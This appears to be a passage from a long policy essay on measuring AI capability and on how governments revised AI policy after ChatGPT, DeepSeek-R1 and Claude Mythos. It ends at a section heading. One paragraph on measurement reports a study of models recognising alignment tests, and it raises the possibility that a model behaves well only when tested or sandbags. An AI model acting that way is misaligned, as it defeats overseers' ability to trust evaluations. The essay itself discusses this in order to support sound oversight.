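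AI abilities are also very uneven. METR's January note reported that time horizons for operating a computer by looking at its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, and put Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. Abilities vary widely even within AI research. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models. Judgement is another weak spot. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, says METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations they reviewed useful. It adds that newer models have improved at this in a year from "clearly below the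 bar" to "borderline above the bar".

Horizons can understate danger as well as exaggerate it, because danger often has a threshold. If breaking into a hospital network takes a skilled person 30 hours, an increase in the horizon from 20 hours to 40 could matter far more than the earlier tenfold increase from 2 hours to 20.

Extrapolation makes all of these problems worse. METR's tasks are for someone working alone, but most projects that last months involve other people, so it isn't clear what a three-year horizon would mean. METR's note cites one forecasting model in which changing a single assumption, about how much harder each further doubling gets, moves the arrival of an AI that can fully automate coding from 2028 to 2050.

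### Where measurements go wrong

The test result itself can be wrong, and it helps to know in which direction.

*Elicitation* means getting an AI model to perform at its best, for instance by giving it suitable tools and clear instructions. Poor elicitation makes a model look weaker than it is. Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 differ by nearly 30 points only because the setups differed. An overseer worried about capable criminals has reason to look at the higher score, since criminals can adapt a setup too, but a hospital buying a standard product has more reason to go by the lower one. A score is hard to use without a description of how the testers ran the model.

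A test is *saturated* when the best models pass nearly all of it, leaving too few failures to show how good those models are. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's staff called such measurements "extremely noisy" (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). Small technical decisions also start to matter. When METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its statistical model, its estimates of recent models' horizons fell by up to 20%. When METR (2026) enlarged its pool of tasks, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89.

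The human task times used in the comparison contain errors too. For 29% of the tasks Nguyen and Fithian studied, METR had no valid human timings and used an expert's estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how this uncertainty affects the results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. The rate of growth is therefore more certain than the level at any one date. However, METR may have given its harder tasks to more skilled people, a bias that would affect the rate and that ErnestScribbler could not rule out.

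Leaked tests, by contrast, make AI look better than it is. The ARC Prize Foundation kept part of its two earlier tests secret, but it believes AI models have trained on so many similar puzzles that the secret ones are no longer new to them. For example, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the right numbers for the puzzles' colours in its reasoning, although nobody had told it which number stood for which colour. When *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) appeared in May 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on it, a result low enough for the test's designers to attribute to noise. Astra has since scored 95.8%. Familiarity with the format probably explains some of that rise, but Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3's new games indicate that it doesn't explain all of it.

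Some models behave differently when they detect a test. METR's *Notes* describes a November 2026 study in which AI agents examined 19 alignment tests, which look at how a model behaves, and 36 capability tests. Recent models are getting better at telling the two kinds apart, often by spotting that a setting looks fake. A model that can do this could behave well only during tests, or sandbag by deliberately underperforming. The study is not evidence that models do either, but a reassuring result is less reliable if the model could tell that it was being tested.

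Public tests also miss models that developers have built but not released. METR's published horizons cover only public models, and not all of those. METR had unusual access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the assessment's central estimate is that capabilities are now advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't check most of the reasons for that estimate. Developers also choose which of their own test results to publish.

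Finally, success on a test may not carry over to ordinary work. Udinmwen, citing OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. That is much lower than one would expect from a 27-hour horizon. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) finds that the 80%-reliability horizons implied by METR's data are 33 times as long as those OpenAI sees internally and 41 times as long as Google's.

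Those ratios are uncertain. Naam estimated these models' horizons from an index of general capability instead of using METR's own measurements. A company's real task list may also include jobs that nobody could finish as described, which would lower the internal figures. Those figures also lack detailed data from Anthropic. Even if the true gap were a third of Naam's estimate, a board that planned its staffing around published horizons would still be badly disappointed.

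### How well experts have forecast AI

Overseers also need beliefs about what AI will be able to do, which they can check only by waiting. The people best placed to forecast AI have often been wrong, mostly by underestimating it.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, made forecasts. They worked alone at first, then in teams, and tried to persuade one another. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. The experts in AI gave it an 8.6% chance. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. Across four questions about AI tests, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability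 of about 10%, and the experts about 25%.

One unlikely event doesn't discredit a forecaster, since things with a 2% chance sometimes happen. Four misses in the same direction are stronger evidence, though not four times as strong, because the same unexpected progress probably caused them all. The superforecasters did worse than the specialists here, even though they were chosen for their accuracy on other subjects.

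The institute now regularly surveys a panel of several hundred experts about AI, so it can track how their forecasts change as well as whether they come true. Many of these forecasts, including the median forecast of 2050 for AGI, cannot be scored for years.

Forecasts of METR's horizons can be checked sooner, and their record is more mixed. In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt looked back at arguments for very fast progress that year in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). Such progress might have meant eight-hour horizons by then, but GPT-5 had reached less than two and a half hours. METR's own first extrapolation is likely to prove too slow. It predicted that horizons would reach a working month, or 167 hours, in 2030. If they start from 27 hours and double every 3.6 months, they would reach that length in about September 2027.

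In January 2026, Cotra forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. In March, after the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6, Cotra, by then working at METR, wrote that the forecast already looked much too low. November's figure of 27 hours is close to the original forecast, but METR had changed its tasks. It is therefore hard to tell whether the January forecast was good and Cotra overreacted in March to one noisy measurement, or whether the new tasks are harder and the old ones would have given a much higher figure.

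### What to expect of an overseer

Specialists with full access to the data can be wrong by a factor of two about the present and by years about the future, so it is reasonable to ask a bank supervisor for a dated range, but not for an exact figure. With METR's traditional margin of a factor of two each way, such a belief could read: "On 20 November 2026, the best public AI models completed about half of self-contained software tasks that take a skilled person somewhere between 14 and 54 hours." The margin comes from the older tasks and may be too narrow for the new ones.

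As evidence ages, the range should widen mainly at the top, since the best available AI rarely gets worse. After three months with no new evidence, the same overseer should still allow for 14 hours but raise the upper figure to about 96. The supervisor's belief about unskilled attackers isn't naturally measured in hours, so its range would run from the success rate of novices in the latest trial to the rate testers achieved with the best setup they could build.

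The date also matters because an overseer deserves criticism for a wrong belief only if it fell outside the range supported by the evidence available at the time. A ministry that assumed in 2022 that no AI would win Olympiad gold by 2025 agreed with nearly everyone who had studied the question, so it would be unfair to call it negligent. An agency that still relies in December 2026 on test results from early 2025 does deserve criticism, because newer results have been public for months.

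## Tracing policy changes after ChatGPT to the beliefs that failed

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Within a year the European Union, the United Kingdom, the United States and China had all changed how they dealt with AI. ChatGPT had proved them wrong to some extent, but governments also change policy because voters are worried, because companies ask them to, or because someone else has taken office. A new rule doesn't by itself show that the old one rested on a false belief about AI.

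### A method for tracing a reversal

The analyst first writes down the rule that applied before the event and the belief about AI that the rule depended on to make sense. The analyst then records what the event showed about that belief and the rule that applied afterwards. The last and hardest step is to test other explanations for the change.

| Explanation | What the analyst would expect to find |
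|---|---|
| Corrected belief | Officials describe AI differently, and the new rule covers more than the product that prompted it |
| Publicity | The change follows heavy press coverage and deals mainly with the product in the news |
| Lobbying | The new wording resembles what an interested group had asked for |
| Change of government | The rule changes when the people in charge do, without new evidence about AI |
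| Change of values | Officials describe AI as they did before but weigh its risks and benefits differently |

Several of these explanations can be true at once. Dated drafts help separate them, because a change already under way before ChatGPT's release must have begun for another reason.

### The EU before ChatGPT

The EU's AI Act suits this method because it left a long record of drafts. The European Commission proposes EU laws. The Council, which represents national governments, and the elected Parliament each agree on their own version and then negotiate a common one.

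In April 2021 the European Commission proposed banning a few uses of AI and setting strict requirements for "high-risk" ones. An AI system's risk class depended on its intended purpose, as in older EU law on product safety. The list of high-risk uses covered dangers that had already appeared or were likely to appear soon, and the Commission could add to it only within areas fixed in advance. The Commission would review the list every year, and it planned to evaluate the whole framework five years after the law began to apply.

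This design makes sense if a company decides what an AI system is for before selling it, so that officials can judge the danger from the purpose. It also requires new dangers to appear slowly enough, and resemble known ones closely enough, for yearly additions to a list to cover them.

The Commission had consulted a group of 52 experts and received 1,215 responses to a public consultation. The consultation closed in June 2020, within weeks of OpenAI's announcement of GPT-3, a language model that could attempt almost any task involving text. But the proposal barely addressed such models. Coulter and Mukherjee (2023), in *Behind EU lawmakers' challenge to rein in ChatGPT and generative AI*, counted a single use of the word "chatbot" in its 108 pages.

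National governments noticed the gap a year before ChatGPT and at first chose to leave it open. In November 2021 Slovenia, which then held the Council's rotating presidency, circulated a draft, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021). It added an article that treated general-purpose AI as having no intended purpose, so selling or using it would not trigger any of the law's requirements. The recital, quoted in Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021), gave examples such as question answering, translation and video generation. The drafters knew that some AI has many uses, but they seem to have believed that it poses no danger until someone turns it into a product with a purpose.

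France took over the presidency in January 2022 and reversed the exclusion that May. According to Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022), the new text covered general-purpose systems that "may be used as high risk AI systems". The Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) argued for inclusion the same month, citing GPT-3 and similar models. In October, Open Future's *Future of Life Institute open letter for the inclusion of GPAI* (2022) reported that ten civil society organisations wanted duties on the developers. The employers' federation BusinessEurope objected that broad regulation of general-purpose AI contradicted the logic of a risk-based law.

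The governments' ambassadors unanimously agreed on a final Council text on 18 November 2022, twelve days before ChatGPT came out, and ministers adopted it six days after the release. In it, the Council of the EU (2022) told developers of general-purpose AI to read "intended purpose" as "possible use". Some of the high-risk requirements would apply to any system that might serve a high-risk use, once the Commission had worked out how to adapt them. The Commission would have up to 18 months after the law entered into force to do this. Developers could avoid these requirements by ruling out all high-risk uses in the instructions, provided they did so in good faith and had no good reason to expect misuse. The recital still used image and speech recognition as its example of a general-purpose function.

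Before ChatGPT, the Council had given up the idea that every AI system has one purpose, although its remedy was weak and would have taken effect slowly. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) is therefore too sweeping when it describes ChatGPT as having caught European policymakers off guard.

### What the EU changed afterwards

Parliament fits the description better. Its two lead negotiators, Brando Benifei and Dragoş Tudorache, published a draft report in April 2022. The European Parliament (2022) said they opposed excluding any type of AI in advance, including general-purpose AI. Yet their report contained no amendments on general-purpose AI (Open Future), and Agence Europe quoted Tudorache assuring vendors of such systems that they would bear no "regulatory burden". As late as February 2023, Tudorache told Reuters that generative AI was "not going to be covered" in depth.

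Two months later Parliament postponed a committee vote because of ChatGPT and similar systems, as Agence Europe's *AI Act, emergence of new artificial intelligence systems such as ChatGPT* reported. A small group of members rewrote the text in 11 days. Their *Compromise proposal on General purpose AI systems/value chain* (2023) put duties on anyone who develops a "foundational model", an AI trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. Whatever the model was later used for, its developer would have to test it and reduce foreseeable risks, with the help of independent experts, before putting it on the market. A new AI Office would track very large training runs and report every year on how foundational models were developing and spreading. The full Parliament adopted its position in June.

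Parliament's draft went well beyond the Council's text, which based a developer's duties on whether customers might use the system for something on the high-risk list. Parliament's members had come to think that a capable model needs checking regardless of its use. The draft recital mentions that such models can do tasks for which nobody specifically trained them.

The final negotiations combined the two approaches over the objections of France, Germany and Italy, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act’, Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise*. The 2024 law covers "general-purpose AI models", which it defines by the wide range of tasks they can perform. According to *AI Benchmarks and Datasets for LLM Evaluation* (2024), developers must document these models and publish a summary of their training data, with lighter duties for open-source models and additional ones for models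 that pose a "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training compute exceeds a threshold, which the Commission can amend. The law also kept a definition from a compromise text by the Council of the EU (2023), which linked systemic risk to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the standard moves as AI improves.

### How much of this was due to ChatGPT

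A change of leadership may explain part of the Council's shift in 2022, since France replaced Slovenia between the two drafts. It can't explain Parliament's shift, because Benifei and Tudorache led the work before and after it. Lobbying is a weak explanation for the timing, because the civil society groups had asked for duties on developers in October 2022 and Tudorache was still unpersuaded the following February.

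Publicity is much harder to dismiss as an explanation. Coulter and Mukherjee describe an explosion of public interest and an open letter about the dangers of AI from an organisation backed by Elon Musk, to which a dozen members of Parliament replied with their own letter. OpenAI also released a stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023, so there was new evidence about capability as well as headlines in the two months when Parliament changed its mind.

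But publicity and a corrected belief are compatible explanations here. ChatGPT was only a modest advance on models that programmers could already use, but it showed that millions of people would use general-purpose AI directly, with no company in between to give it a purpose. The Slovenian exclusion had depended on there being such a company. ChatGPT's popularity was therefore the evidence against the old belief, and lawmakers learned of it through the same publicity as everyone else.

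The breadth of Parliament's text also suggests that members had changed their minds about more than chatbots. Most of the duties applied to all foundation models, and only one additional paragraph dealt with generative AI. That paragraph included a duty to disclose copyrighted training data, which has more to do with the interests of authors and artists than with what AI can do. Without ChatGPT, the EU would probably still have regulated general-purpose AI, but with weaker rules, closer to the Council's.

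### The United Kingdom, the United States and China

Britain published its white paper on AI in March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, so the release cannot have overturned it. The government proposed that existing regulators apply five general principles to AI in their own fields, with no new law or regulator for the time being. In April it announced £100 million for a taskforce on foundation models. In November it hosted a summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the EU acknowledged that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. That month the government also turned the taskforce into an AI Safety Institute that tests such models.

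The government stopped believing that ministers could rely on sector regulators and published information to know what the newest AI could do. In control terms, it gave itself a better sensor but no new powers to stop a release, because it still believed that existing law and developers' cooperation would suffice for the time being. Rishi Sunak was prime minister throughout, so a change of government does not explain the shift. The influence of developers is harder to rule out, since Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in May, and so is a wish for Britain to lead on a subject that was getting heavy press coverage.

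The White House had published a Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in October 2022. It was non-binding advice, mostly about automated systems that affect people's rights and opportunities, such as those used in hiring or lending. In July 2023 seven companies promised the White House to have insiders and outsiders test their models before release. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to tell the government about their training runs and safety tests.

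By then officials believed a model could be dangerous because of what it might help someone do, such as build a weapon, even if nobody used it to make decisions about people. The order's definition of a "dual-use foundation model" covered any sufficiently large and broadly useful model with such abilities, not only chatbots. As in Britain, the administration still relied on developers to act on the test results, and the order did not let officials block a release. Part of the shift again predates ChatGPT. In October 2022 the Commerce Department had restricted exports of advanced chips to China, partly because of their use in military AI.

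President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the first day of the new administration. His administration objected to the burden on innovation, and no recent test or incident had shown that large models were harmless. The reversal came from a change of government and values, and an analyst who traced it to a failed belief about capability would probably be wrong.

China had rules for AI-generated content before ChatGPT appeared. Its November 2022 regulations on "deep synthesis" already covered software that writes text or holds a conversation. In April 2023, a draft of separate rules on generative AI required generated content to be true and accurate. The final version, published in July, required providers only to take effective steps to improve accuracy and reliability, and exempted AI that companies do not offer to the public.

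Officials may have realised that no developer of a language model could meet the original standard, which would mean they had corrected a mistaken belief about reliability. Or they may have wanted to help Chinese companies catch up with American ones. The exemption fits the second explanation better, but the two versions alone aren't enough to establish the motive. Both versions reflect the belief that the main danger lies in what the public reads and sees.

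### A general correction or one more product on the list

One test of whether overseers corrected the general assumption is whether their new rules would cover the next surprising kind of AI without an amendment. China's measures come closest to just adding the latest product to the rules, because they cover services that generate content for the public. The American order and the EU's final law did better because both define models by their abilities. Britain's institute can examine whatever appears next, but somebody else has to act on its findings.

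Even in the EU, the correction was partial. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) calls the law's definition part of a fundamental reconceptualisation of AI. That is fair for models, but the rules for AI systems still classify them largely by intended purpose. Boine and Rolnick's *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act* (2023) compared fitting general-purpose AI into this scheme to putting a square peg in a round hole, and the negotiators eventually added a separate set of rules for it.

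The assumption that AI changes slowly has been harder to correct. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, 52 months after the Commission proposed the AI Act. If time horizons doubled every seven months, as METR estimated for the years since 2019, they grew about 170-fold in that time. The power to update thresholds helps only if regulators use it quickly.

These measures have fared differently since. Britain kept its institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. China added rules on labelling AI-generated content that September. The American order is no longer in force. The EU's law survives, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the law's rules for high-risk systems, the oldest part of its design. In April 2026 the Council of the EU (2026) was still working out its position on several amendments, including one on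 who should supervise an AI system when the same company developed both the system and the general-purpose model inside it, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT.

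## Tracing policy changes after DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Mythos

The policy effects of two later surprises are harder to trace than those of ChatGPT, because by then governments were bargaining over AI as well as learning about it. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that upset American assumptions about China. In April 2026 the American developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it would not put on general sale because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

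### What DeepSeek-R1 called into question

R1 is a reasoning model that anyone can download. DeepSeek reported that it scored 79.8% on the 2024 problems from AIME, an American mathematics contest for school pupils, compared with 79.2% for OpenAI's o1. OpenAI had previewed o1 only four months earlier.

Many people in Washington had believed that China was far behind. In May 2024, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google who had chaired a national commission on AI, estimated the American lead at two or three years. R1 showed that this was wrong for released models. The real lead was longer than the gap between released models, though, because OpenAI had a much stronger successor to o1, the still unreleased o3, which it had announced a month before R1 appeared.

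A second belief was that limits on chip exports would hold China back. After the US restrictions of October 2022, Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, designed the H800, whose connections to other chips were slow enough to stay within the limits. The US government did not close that loophole until October 2023, and DeepSeek trained R1's base model on H800s. R1 was therefore good evidence that the first version of the controls had a loophole, but it was weak evidence about the tighter version, which had had little time to work. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was never money but the ban on advanced chips.

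The third belief was that only companies able to spend hundreds of millions of dollars could build a frontier model. R1 weakened this belief more than the others, largely because of a single number.

### What the $5.6 million paid for

Newspapers widely reported that R1 had cost less than $6 million to train. The figure comes from DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the general model from which it built R1. Training V3 took 2.788 million hours of chip time, and DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 an hour:

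2.788 million × $2 = $5.576 million

This figure covers one successful training run at an assumed rental price for the chips. DeepSeek stated in the same report that it excluded earlier research and experiments. It also excludes salaries and the price of the hardware. The run used 2,048 chips for about 57 days. At roughly $30,000 each, those chips would cost about $60 million to buy. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that all the servers available to DeepSeek cost about $1.6 billion. The extra training that turned V3 into R1 cost $294,000, according to a paper DeepSeek published in September 2025.

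DeepSeek reported V3's training cost honestly, but people compared it with the wrong things, such as American companies' whole budgets. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, offered a closer comparison in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025). He wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and that the cost of reaching a given level of capability was falling about fourfold a year. At that rate, a model that cost $30 million to train would cost about $7.5 million a year later, so V3 was roughly on trend. Amodei sells a competing product and supports export controls, which is a reason for some caution, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on his motives.

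After DeepSeek-R1, some people replaced one mistake with the opposite one. On 27 January 2025 Nvidia lost about $590 billion of its market value as investors decided that AI would need fewer chips. By that summer the company was worth more than before the fall. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said that DeepSeek had used about 2,000 chips and that India had some 15,000 available. That comparison is an incomplete measure of what India needed for a frontier model, because it leaves out DeepSeek's failed experiments and the staff who had learned from them. Others concluded that export controls were useless.

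A belief record would have limited the damage, because it would have listed "a frontier model costs $6 million" and "the last training run of V3 would cost $6 million to rent" as separate claims with different consequences. The second matters to a regulator because it means that a company that already has the chips and the knowledge can produce another such model cheaply. V3's training compute was also below the level at which EU law presumes systemic risk.

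Several governments soon banned DeepSeek's app from official devices. Most cited concerns about data going to China, which would have applied equally to a much weaker chatbot, so the bans are weak evidence of what officials thought AI could do.

### American chip policy after R1

If R1 had simply corrected Washington's picture of China, chip policy should have moved in one direction. It went back and forth.

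| Date | Decision | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | The outgoing Biden administration limits how many advanced chips most countries can buy | An older belief that China could get chips through third countries; the rule came a week before R1 |
| April 2025 | The Trump administration requires a licence to sell China the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip | Partly a corrected belief, partly an escalating trade war |
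| May 2025 | It withdraws the Biden limits | Change of government |
| July 2025 | It promises to license the H20 after all | Trade bargaining |
| August 2025 | Nvidia and its rival AMD agree to hand over 15% of revenue from these sales | Money |
| December 2025 | President Trump says China may buy the much stronger H200, with 25% going to the government | Money, bargaining, and a belief about Huawei |
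| January 2026 | The Commerce Department replaces a presumption of refusal for such chips with case-by-case review | It carries out the December decision |

The April decision is the strongest candidate for a correction. Reasoning models like R1 do much of their computing while they answer, and the H20 is well suited to that, though weak for training. An official who had thought only about training would have seen no reason to restrict the H20 before R1. But the decision also came within days of very large tariff increases by both sides.

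In the three months before the July reversal, nobody had produced new evidence that the H20 was harmless. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the sales to a deal over Chinese rare-earth magnets, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the H20 as a negotiating chip. Anyone who took the reversal as a sign that Washington now thought less of Chinese AI would have been wrong.

Beliefs about America's lead did change in this period. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, said in June 2025 that China was perhaps three to six months behind, far less than Schmidt's two or three years. He concluded that America should sell more chips, because Chinese developers who could not buy from Nvidia would make Huawei, China's main chip designer, a stronger competitor. Supporters of export controls drew the opposite conclusion from the same short lead. Correcting an overseer's belief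 about capability may therefore not settle the policy if people disagree about how the other side will respond. Beliefs about that response are also part of a process model, and R1 provided no evidence about them.

According to Bloomberg, officials were swayed in December by the view that Huawei already sold systems of comparable performance. That view may have been right about a single system but misleading about how many China could build. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres, a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, had only about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones use more energy for the same work. Comparing two sites can't give the ratio between two countries, but a gap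 of about fourteen to one makes it hard to believe that chips had stopped mattering.

### The dispute over why the gap narrowed

Chinese models are closer to the leading models than China's much smaller computing capacity would suggest. One proposed explanation is *distillation*, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The technique is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. OpenAI said soon after R1's release that it had evidence of DeepSeek doing this. DeepSeek later said it had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's outputs, but that web pages in V3's training data contained some.

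On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial" scale (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026). In November a Reuters investigation, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), quoted an unnamed American official as saying that Washington regards distillation as the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that distillation was one factor among several. In July, Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique.

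Both sides have a stake in their explanations. The official's explanation lets US officials keep believing that American developers are well ahead and that chip controls work, with copying as the only gap. People close to Chinese developers would naturally prefer to credit those developers' engineers. Even if the agencies' accusation is entirely accurate, it establishes only that distillation happened at scale, not that it accounts for most of the progress.

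Each cause has a different remedy. If distillation is the main cause, American developers could regain their lead by detecting and blocking the accounts that collect outputs. If Chinese engineers have mostly found ways to do more with fewer chips, blocking accounts will achieve little, and an administration that expected it to work will be surprised again. Blocking would also test the official's claim, because Chinese progress should slow within a few model generations if the official is right and chip supplies stay about the same. Until someone has such evidence, an overseer's record should list distillation as a contributing cause of unknown size.

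### How Mythos reached the world's financial officials

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The company said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and had found nearly all of them without human guidance. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine by connecting to it. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tools had run five million times without detecting the flaw. Mythos had also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into full control of a machine.

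Anthropic gave the model to 11 named partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so they could repair their systems first. Some press reports put the total at about 40, others at about 50.

Within days, Bessent and Jerome Powell, who chaired the Federal Reserve, called in the heads of large American banks. The Next Web's *UK banks get their Mythos briefing within days* lists the chief executives of Citigroup, Bank of America, Morgan Stanley, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs among them. Powell usually keeps his distance from the Treasury, so people familiar with the meeting took his presence as a sign that officials saw a threat to the whole financial system. The Bank of Canada held a similar meeting, and British authorities arranged to brief the largest banks, insurers and exchanges.

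The following week, finance ministers, central bankers and regulators were in Washington for the spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. Mythos dominated the talks, according to The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn*, although most attendees had expected to discuss conflict in the Middle East, private credit and government debt. Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, said everyone wanted a framework to work within, but she did not think one existed.

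Most European supervisors had not been able to test the model. François-Louis Michaud, the new head of the European Banking Authority, said his agency was starting to consider how best to respond. He added that it had worked on cyber threats for years, had been hiring specialists, and had gained powers over banks' main technology suppliers. In control-loop terms, the authority had a goal and some means of action but couldn't observe what had changed. An executive at a big bank in Europe was in the same position, and said the situation was obviously serious if Anthropic's account was true, but that it was too early to know.

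The invented bank supervisor described earlier assumed on 16 March, without giving a source, that no developer had a model much better at breaking into networks than those on sale. Anthropic's partners had been using Mythos for several weeks by 7 April, so that assumption was probably already false or soon would be. The supervisor's first line, about models on sale, could still have been true because Mythos wasn't on sale.

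### The order that Trump shelved and then signed

The American government had until then mostly left AI developers alone. By early May, officials were discussing much stronger oversight. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, compared it to that of the Food and Drug Administration, which decides whether a medicine may go on sale.

The draft that emerged was far milder. It set up a voluntary process in which developers could show the government their most capable models up to 90 days before releasing them to other partners, and it expressly ruled out compulsory licensing. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes how the White House invited company leaders to a signing ceremony on 21 May and cancelled it about three hours before it was due to start. Sacks, who had left his White House post in March, had telephoned the president that morning.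 Trump said he disliked parts of the order and did not want anything to hinder America's lead over China. *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026) cites reports that Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk had also spoken to Trump. Musk denied killing the order, according to The Standard's *Who killed Trump's AI order*.

The dispute within the White House was only partly about AI's abilities. Bessent, chief of staff Susie Wiles and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross saw Mythos as a national security emergency. Sacks repeatedly questioned Anthropic's claims in April, but by May he was predicting that Chinese and other models would have advanced cyber abilities within six months. He wanted the government to strengthen American computer systems and leave American companies alone, and he worried that voluntary reviews would later become compulsory. A better briefing on Mythos would probably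 not have changed his advice.

On 2 June Trump signed a nearly identical order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The main change was that the 90 days had become 30 (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). No public evidence about AI from those twelve days explains why he changed his mind, so the causes are more likely political. Shortly before the cancelled ceremony, more than 60 of his supporters, including Steve Bannon, had urged him to go further and make testing compulsory.

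The shorter period also reduced the number of models officials would have to review at once. Frazier and Rozenshtein mention that developers recently released six models in three months. At that rate, officials who took the full 90 days would have about six models under review at any one time, compared with about two if they took 30 days.

Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, calls the order a fundamental shift and says Mythos partly inspired the earlier draft. The administration now accepted that officials should examine some models before release, but the correction was narrow. The order tells the National Security Agency (NSA) to decide which models count as "covered frontier models" by testing their advanced cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would fall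 outside the definition. Biden's order named several kinds of danger, so it does better than this one on the test applied earlier to the responses to ChatGPT, which was whether a rule would cover the next surprise without an amendment.

The promise that reviews would be voluntary was soon in doubt. Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026), a non-profit's lawsuit for documents, alleges that a Commerce Department directive to Anthropic on 12 June led within ninety minutes to the worldwide suspension of two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The department relied on export-control powers that it had never before used to control access to an AI model. It first restored access to Mythos 5 for selected "trusted partners", then lifted all the controls on 30 June. Under the order, the section on frontier models cannot be read as authorising compulsory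 licensing, but agencies keep their existing powers.

### A framework that outsiders cannot read

Officials finished the review framework on time at the start of August but declined to publish it. The tests and thresholds are classified. The framework itself is unclassified, but *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026) reported that only participating companies would see the details. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had already reviewed a draft. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News).

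Protect Democracy's lawsuit led to the release of 132 pages of records that month. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) found them largely uninformative. The administration later declined to hand over key documents despite an agreement with the non-profit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

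Keeping the tests secret makes sense because developers could otherwise train models to pass them, and attackers could learn what the government fears most. These reasons don't apply to the procedure. If the procedure is secret too, Congress can't tell what the administration believes about AI, and a bank can't tell whether anyone has examined the model it is about to buy.

One public detail of the plan is that it would exempt lower-cost open models, according to Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. The exemption makes sense as a safety measure only if such models are too weak to be dangerous, but R1 was a cheap open model that performed nearly as well as the best models on sale. Officials may have had reasons unrelated to capability, such as sparing smaller American developers from vetting or helping them compete with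 Chinese ones.

### Who controls the testing centre

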